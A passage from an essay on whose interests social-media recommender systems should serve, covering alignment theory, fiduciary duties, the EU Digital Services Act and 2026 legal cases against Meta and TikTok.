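Now E wins, although no group has changed its preference between E and V and no group ranks F first. A Borda count may therefore fail to protect users if the company controls which options are on the ballot. The vote also gives the company as much weight as all its users together, and someone has to decide whether that is fair.

### The company still sets the weights

The same objection applies outside voting, because a company still sets the weights, writes the survey questions and decides which versions to launch, however many principals it recognises. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have tried different wordings to find survey questions whose answers match their existing measures of quality, and that platforms can use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its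 "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the users who answered it had less influence than it seemed, because the company had picked the question for the answers it would produce.

A survey may also have little effect even when the ranking formula includes its results. Launch tests typically run for one or two weeks and use measures such as clicks and posts seen. If including the survey results reduces clicks, engineers may give them less weight after the next test. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that companies often tie employees' performance measures and incentives to engagement, so engineers may have personal reasons to do this.

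Stray and his co-authors accept that companies have this power. They wrote in 2023 that every recommender must be useful to its operator by some measure. But a recommender can be useful to its operator without earning as much as possible. In the invented example, V is useful to the company because it brings in 7 more than a chronological feed does, even though E would bring in 18 more. The difficulty is getting the company to accept the smaller gain.

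Outside checks might help. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) proposes that platforms continuously run experiments of at least 12 months in which some users are exempt from design changes. Platforms would publish the combined results and submit the experiments to independent audits, so outsiders could learn about long-term effects that a two-week launch test misses.

Another approach is to let people outside the company set the weights. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray recalls that people often asked him whether a platform would adopt rankings like his. Members of his team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use or create their own feeds. Whoever creates a feed will still set its weights, but a user who dislikes the result can choose another feed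 without leaving the network.

The objection is right that calling users principals changes little unless they also gain some power. But people can have a legitimate claim to something that someone else can withhold, so it doesn't follow that a recommender ought to serve the company.

### Verdicts relative to a principal

LaCroix analyses misalignment along three axes: whether the system's objective captures what a principal wants, whether the principal can observe and check the system, and whose interests count. Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on another. If X had a perfect measure of its long-run income and could check everything its ranker did, there would be no misalignment on the first two axes with X as principal, but its users might still want a different feed.

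For LaCroix, alignment without qualification means complete alignment on every axis for all relevant principals, and he argues that this notion is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems. A simple calculation shows why such alignment would be rare. If n principals each have one favourite among m possible feeds, and the favourites are random and independent, the chance that they all share the same favourite is

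(1/m)ⁿ⁻¹

With ten feeds, the chance of agreement is 1 in 10 for two principals and 1 in 1,000 for four. Real interests are not independent, as the clickbait case shows, so agreement may be much more common. "Incoherent" also seems too strong, because we can say exactly what would make one feed best for everyone even when no such feed is available. Complete alignment can therefore be unattainable and still meaningful. LaCroix himself accepts that narrow systems are suited to it. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a precise goal and few direct stakeholders.

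LaCroix's account is less clear about who can be a principal. He defines the alignment problem as one that arises when a human principal delegates a task to an AI system. Yet he also lets people who are merely affected by the system count as principals, and they may have delegated nothing. He calls these people stakeholders and contrasts them with "shareholders", his term for everyone directly involved in creating, deploying or profiting from the system. Shareholders include end users as well as companies and regulators, so a conflict between a recommender's company and its users is a conflict among shareholders. But he expects the most serious cases to arise where stakeholders and shareholders are different people, which fits harm to the public better than it fits a feed that wastes its users' time.

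LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex goals, because anyone who could measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal could use the measurement to design a better proxy. But some measurements are too slow and expensive for a ranker to optimise. A six-month experiment may show that one feed leaves people worse off than another, and that result can support a verdict about alignment even if it doesn't indicate which of a thousand posts to show next.

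### Serving one party at another's expense

Judging a system aligned with one party and misaligned with another describes a conflict but doesn't settle whether the system as a whole has failed. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues treat alignment as a relation among the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Alignment fails, for example, when the system serves the developer at the user's expense. By this standard, the recommender in the invented example is misaligned even though it does what the company wants.

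But the phrase "at the user's expense" requires a baseline. Compared with a chronological feed, E leaves users 4 worse off and V leaves nobody worse off. If E is the baseline, switching to V leaves the company 11 worse off, and the company could complain that V serves users at the company's expense. A chronological feed is a reasonable baseline for a service that used to have one, but it would need to be justified for a service that never did.

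In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed that AI should follow principles that emerge from a fair process. People who disagree about politics might still accept the same procedure for deciding how a feed should treat political posts. It could also supply a rule for settling conflicts between people, which Russell's standard of human preferences lacks.

LaCroix replies that agreeing on a procedure would not remove imperfect proxies or make the system easier to inspect, and that some participants would have more power and expertise than others. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Both have a point, but we don't need a complete theory of fairness to recognise some unfair processes. If a company alone chooses the measure, the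 options and the weights, and its users find out from leaked files, the process is unfair by almost any account.

### A tool that serves its owner

Some people would say that a tool is aligned if it does what its owner wants, and that complaints about engagement recommenders are really complaints about the owner's motives. A crowbar isn't defective merely because a burglar uses it. This view has the advantage of not treating a business decision as a technical fault. It also reserves "misaligned" for systems that don't do what their owners want, a failure that many people find more alarming.

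However, motives explain some of the harm poorly. If Facebook's managers meant what they said in 2018 about meaningful interaction, a good motive led to a feed with more outrage. A long A/B test can also select a ranker that changes people's politics even if nobody wants it to.

The crowbar comparison is also misleading because only the burglar uses the crowbar, whereas two parties use a feed. The company uses it to earn money, and readers use it to find posts worth reading. Someone can consistently say that the feed serves the company and fails the readers. The two sides then disagree only about which principal to assume when someone says "aligned" without naming one. Korinek and Balwit avoid this ambiguity by using separate terms for alignment with the operator and alignment with society.

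### Whether relativity makes verdicts arbitrary

Verdicts that depend on a principal need not be arbitrary, even though a critic might seem able to reach any verdict by choosing a suitable principal. Toxicity, for example, depends on the species but is still a matter of fact. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog.

Verdicts become arbitrary when people choose the principal or standard after seeing the results. Großmann warns of a related problem with intentions, which nobody can observe directly. An intention could mean what people told the system to do, what they were ultimately trying to achieve, what they thought would happen, or a result they would have approved of. Unless we specify the intention independently of the outcome, we can later describe almost any harm as unintended and explain every failure as misalignment.

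In Großmann's example, an AI system invents the transformer in 2000. Given what people wanted and knew then, the system might reasonably count as aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, the same system could count as misaligned under a purely retrospective test. He proposes fixing the target in advance and compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time.

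Critics who choose a standard after seeing the results can make a harmless feed look misaligned. Suppose a critic checks such a feed against ten independent standards, each with a 5% chance of showing harm by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the critic could report only the failed standard. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge limited this risk by registering ten main outcomes in advance. Three showed significant effects, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the ten were independent. Critics of X's feed could likewise name a principal, a standard and an alternative feed before they collect any data.

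Großmann is right that a harmful outcome alone doesn't establish misalignment. Suppose one ranking gives users a 90% chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 10% chance of losing 20, while another gives them a certain gain of 5. The first has an expected value of 7, so a recommender that chooses it is aligned with users even if they end up losing 20.

The warning applies less strongly to a recommender that keeps causing the same harm. An invention happens once, but an operator delivers its feed millions of times and can see the results. Repeated harm is evidence about the feed's expected value, and an operator that keeps the feed is making a new decision with better information. Mark's engagement model, for example, might have been socially aligned when he launched it, given what he could have known then, and misaligned once he had learned about the polarisation.

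### Grounds for choosing a principal

Choosing a principal in advance prevents people from changing it to suit the result, but the choice still needs a justification. One justification is delegation, since economists identify the principal as the party who delegates a task. The company delegates producing engagement to its ranker, and users delegate the choice of which posts they will see out of thousands. By this standard, an engagement recommender has at least two principals, and it may be judged aligned with one and misaligned with another.

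Few users opt out of a ranked feed, and a company could reply that they merely accept what it offers. Research on Twitter in 2022, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, put the share who had left the ranked feed at between 1% and 10%. But few people change any default, so this is weak evidence that the rest chose the ranking or are happy with it.

The company controls the recommender, which is a reason to count it as the principal. Control is a good guide to what the recommender will do and who is responsible for the results, but it doesn't establish whom the recommender should serve. A guardian, for example, controls a child's money but is supposed to spend it for the child's benefit. If control were enough to make someone the principal, a person could make a system aligned by seizing it and using it for their own ends.

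Another possibility is to count everyone the system affects. This includes outsiders, who have neither delegated anything nor gained any control. But it also includes rival companies that lose customers to a popular feed, and few people think the feed should serve those companies. Being affected seems a better reason to be protected from serious harm than to be counted as a principal.

We can treat that protection as a limit on what the recommender may do for its principal. In the invented example, suppose the company is the principal, but its feed may not leave users or outsiders worse off than a chronological feed would. E breaks this limit because it leaves users worse off by 4 and outsiders by 3. V leaves neither group worse off and brings the company 7 more than a chronological feed would, so it is the company's best choice within the limit. V is also the best choice if users are the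 principal. People who disagree about the principal can therefore reach the same verdict if they accept the same limit.

A company's public promises can also be grounds for counting someone as a principal. Zhang and Chen (2016), in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, wrote as Facebook engineers that the goal of its feed was to "show you the stories that matter most to you". They added that likes, clicks, comments and shares don't always reveal what is most meaningful, and that the company asked over a thousand people a day to rate their experience. Facebook thus named users as the principal and set a standard beyond engagement. Because it did so publicly and in advance, a critic who relies on that standard is not choosing a target to fit the results.

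A promise of this kind is vague, and the company can replace it with a weaker one. A company that promised nothing would escape criticism on this ground, and outsiders would have no claim because nobody promised them anything. Whether such a promise creates a legal duty is a separate question.

When someone asks whether a personal feed on a large social platform is aligned without saying with whom, delegation and promises together make a good case for treating users as the principal. The company also has a claim, since it built the ranker for its own purposes and has to cover its costs, but that claim doesn't require the feed to earn as much as possible. The same reasoning can give a different answer for another part of the same service. Advertisers pay X to place their ads, so they are among the principals of the module that places them. Users who see the ads have a stronger claim to be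 protected from harm than to have the module serve their interests.

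## What each boundary implies for law and design

Anyone who judges a feed misaligned with its users still has to decide what to fix and who should fix it. If the fault is in the ranker, engineers can give it a better objective. If it is in the company's incentives, lawmakers can impose a duty or a penalty. If users need software of their own, they could choose a different ranker. If the public is the principal, someone has to assess risks to people who may never open the app.

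### A better objective for the ranker

Engineers can change what a ranker optimises by adding predictions of survey answers, or by scoring posts on values that users choose with sliders. On most platforms, only the operator can make these changes. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness in a case against Meta, suggested that the company could also optimise for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over the long run, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He had found that very short experiments were common practice at Meta.

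An operator can improve its ranker's stated objective and barely change the rankings. Suppose a court orders a company to consider well-being, so its ranker now adds λ times a well-being score to each video's engagement score. One video scores 0.30 for engagement and 0.2 for well-being, and another scores 0.25 and 0.8. The more engaging video still ranks first unless λ exceeds 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083. The company could set λ at 0.01 and truthfully report that its ranker considers well-being. To have an effect, the order would have to specify either a weight, which might soon be out of date, or a result that outsiders can measure.

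Later A/B tests can also wear down a sincere change, as happened to Facebook's penalty on posts that users considered bad for the world.

### A duty or a penalty for the company

A penalty gives the company a reason to change its weights but doesn't specify which ones to use. In the invented example, ranking E earns the company $11 million a month more than V, or $132 million a year. If a regulator has a 30% chance each year of detecting the harm, a $300 million fine has an expected cost of $90 million a year, so the company does better by keeping E. A $500 million fine has an expected cost of $150 million a year, which makes V the better choice. Penalties therefore fail when they are small or when regulators rarely detect the harm.

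A legal duty would specify whose interests the company must serve. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that the law treat some online companies as information fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of the people who depend on them. Balkin reasons that platforms, like doctors, know a great deal about people who cannot easily check how they use that knowledge. He would give platforms duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's, because nobody expects a social network to look after their health in general. A platform could still sell advertisements, but it could not use what it knows about people to manipulate them.

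Existing agency law does not create this relationship. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote a standard legal definition under which an agent acts with the principal's consent and subject to the principal's control. Users have no right to control X's ranker, so the duty would have to rest on their trust and dependence instead. Desai and Riedl also argue that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and should make them part of alignment. They are writing about AI agents that carry out tasks for people, but a feed funded by selling its users' attention raises the same problem.

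Balkin's duty would bind the whole company, so it would cover the choice of measure and the A/B tests as well as the ranker. Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that a company could honour it. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they point out that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American ones are, already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If keeping people online longer raises profits but harms users, the directors face a conflict of loyalties. Khan and Pozen also reject the comparison with doctors, because a platform that earns its money from targeted advertising has an inherent conflict of interest with its users. A strict duty of loyalty would seem to forbid that business, while a lenient one might change little and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

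Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law. Directors cannot justify illegal pollution by pointing to the profits, and a legal duty to users would limit the pursuit of profit in the same way. He accepts that this duty would force some companies to change how they make money, and he sees the duty as compatible with competition law.

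His reply deals with the legal conflict but not with the incentive. In the invented example, a duty to users could rule out E and make V the company's best lawful choice. The directors would still prefer E by $11 million a month, so they would gain from interpreting the duty narrowly. A court might not be able to tell E from V without the company's own experiments. A duty to users also does little to protect outsiders. The company could serve its users loyally by showing them hostile posts that they value on reflection, even if those posts harm other people.

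### A ranker that users choose

Bluesky already lets users choose among rankers built by other people. Anyone with a server can run a feed. When a user opens it, the app requests posts from that server, which returns an ordered list of post identifiers. Bluesky then fetches the posts and displays them.

For this remedy to work, the platform has to give outsiders access to posts, a developer has to build the ranker and pay for its servers, and the user has to select it. If a platform doesn't give this access, outsiders can use browser extensions, but these don't work inside phone apps.

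Only a minority of users leave a platform's ranked feed even for its own chronological one, and probably fewer would look for an independent ranker. If 5% of users in the invented example switched from E to V, and the harm fell evenly on all users, those who switched would recover only $0.45 million of the $9 million a month that users lose under E.

People who choose their own ranker can still be poorly served. An independent ranker that learns only from clicks will repeat the platform's mistakes, and one that needs income may sell advertisements. Choice also does not protect the public from harm caused by feeds that users are happy with.

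### Assessing risks to society

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts the public's interests into law by requiring companies to look for harm themselves. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The system boundary is wide because a company has to consider risks from the design of its service, including its recommender, and from how people use it.

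Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify. The measures it lists include testing and adapting the recommender. Article 38 requires at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The option need not be chronological or the default. TikTok, for example, announced in 2023 that people who turned personalisation off would see videos popular in their area and around the world.

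Companies write these assessments themselves, independent auditors check them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that break the rules. The approach can fail if a company understates its risks and then chooses weak measures to match. The law also doesn't define how much harm to elections or well-being is too much, and people disagree about that. One advantage is that the Commission can act against a careless assessment without first proving how much harm the feed has caused, but this also means that a breach of Article 34 doesn't by itself establish that anyone was harmed.

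### How courts and regulators have drawn the line

Recent cases differ in what the court or regulator judged.

| Case | What the court or regulator judged | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU, TikTok's addictive design | The product, including its recommender | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| EU, TikTok's "rabbit holes" | The recommender and the company's handling of its risks | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
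| Los Angeles, Meta and YouTube | The products' design | Jury verdict, under appeal since July 2026 |
| New Mexico, Meta and child safety | The company's statements, then its product design and conduct | Jury verdict in March 2026, judge's order in August |
| US states, Meta | Nothing, because the parties settled | Proposed settlement, August 2026 |
| New Mexico, Facebook's users | The company's statements | Judge's order, October 2026 |

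In February, the Commission objected to several TikTok features together, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok called the findings false and meritless (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

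The November finding concerns the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. A ranker could correctly detect a teenager's interest in videos about depression and still harm her by showing her hundreds of them, so the Commission's argument does not depend on Russell's claim that recommenders change people's tastes. The Commission is judging the feed by users' welfare rather than by engagement, under which her viewing would count as success.

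The finding also covers the company's conduct. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, but investigators concluded that the company had not analysed them properly or set appropriate safeguards. An official said the case addressed "a business model" built mainly on engagement. TikTok can still examine and contest the evidence before any final decision.

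The Commission opened an investigation into Meta in May 2024, partly over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addiction and rabbit holes among children. Opening an investigation means only that the Commission has suspicions. Officials told Martin that the November finding against TikTok was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

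Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that reform needs binding design rules because companies may otherwise offer quick fixes. Such rules would spare regulators from negotiating with each company, but a rule against one feature may not cover the next one. A ban on infinite scroll, for instance, would not change the ranker's objective.

### Liability without a change to the algorithm

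American courts have mostly judged recommenders under laws on unsafe products, misleading statements and public nuisance. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, and awarded $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict concerns one user and the design of whole products, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking.

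New Mexico's case against Meta dealt more directly with the algorithm. The state alleged, among other things, that recommendation systems steered children towards sexual material and predatory adults. In March, a jury decided the narrower question of whether Meta had misled people about risks to young users. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

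Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a separate trial on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court can order to stop polluting but should not close. The judge adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its goods, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution. The harm reached people outside the platforms because schools, hospitals and the police had to deal with it.

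In August, Judge Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement, that these features harmed teenagers, and that the platforms had contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis. One expert, working from a 2023 state survey, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established causation. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. The first expert's estimate adjusts for other causes recorded in the survey, but unrecorded ones could still make some children both unhappier and heavier users of social media. It also covers all social media, so it can't show how much harm came from Meta's ranking.

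Despite these findings, the judge ordered no changes to the design of Meta's algorithms. He called the state's proposals vague and said they would interfere unreasonably with how Meta runs its business. He refused to appoint a monitor for similar reasons, because the monitor would have had to decide which harms to measure and how much of each was acceptable. He also thought it unfair to restrict features used across the industry when only Meta was before the court.

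He instead ordered changes to other parts of the system around the ranker. Meta must limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes by default. It must also pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. One part of the order does restrict a recommender by barring Meta from recommending a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with the child. In an internal Meta study from 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people that Instagram recommended to groomers. This ban is easy to state and check, unlike an instruction to rank posts for well-being.

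Meta told Source NM that it would appeal. The state's attorney general expects that to take months or even years.

### Whose speech a feed is

The judge's other reason for leaving the algorithms alone was that the law protects speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to control what companies publish, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability as publishers of other people's posts. Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not block the nuisance claim, because the claim concerned Meta's design choices. But he thought ordering Meta to display posts differently would probably violate both laws. A court that accepts this reasoning can hold a company responsible for its design and still be unable to order the most direct fix.

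Companies have reasons to draw the boundary differently in different arguments. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which challenges California's law on feeds for minors, describes the company's feeds as the work of employees who write its policies and design algorithms to curate posts. This description places the ranker inside the company and supports the claim that ranking is the company's own expression. But that claim can weaken a company's protection under Section 230 from liability for other people's content. In 2024, a federal appeals court let some claims proceed against TikTok after its algorithm had promoted a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 does not cover.

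Calvert (2026) objects in *Lessons from New Mexico* to states using nuisance law to have judges redesign services that carry speech. His objection has some merit, since one state judge heard evidence about one company and had no power over its rivals. A legislature could set rules for the whole industry, though the First Amendment would limit those rules too.

### Penalties, settlements and promises

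The two New Mexico awards total $942 million. The Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compares this with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion and reports that investors seemed unconcerned. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in about six days. But New Mexico has about 0.6% of the US population, and awards of the same size per resident in every state would total roughly $150 billion. The deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on whether other states win similar cases.

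A trial in federal court in California began on 18 August, and eight days later a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement with Meta. The California Attorney General's office said the coalition had accused Meta of deploying features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. The settlement does not establish that these allegations are true, and it still needed a court's approval when it was announced.

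Its terms include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Instagram and Facebook and a block on access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to GBH (2026). IAPP adds that only a parent can lift the daily limit. Teenagers would also see prompts offering to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds. These prompts address the ranker more directly than most of the New Mexico order does, but they rely on teenagers to make the change. One teenager interviewed by Stocktonia urged Meta to make the non-personalised feed the default, which would probably affect far more people.

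Under its settlement, Meta would pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar penalties and changes, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). This condition makes sense if Meta fears losing teenagers to less restricted apps. The browser experiment suggests that the fear is reasonable, since people with cleaner feeds spent more time on other sites.

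The largest of these awards, which is also the least related to ranking, came in October, when another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. A jury had found 43,899,720 violations (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to about $570 per violation. The total still equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit.

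Companies can face far larger penalties for public statements about a feed than they have so far faced for the feed itself. This gives their promises to users some legal force, but only when a statement misleads people.
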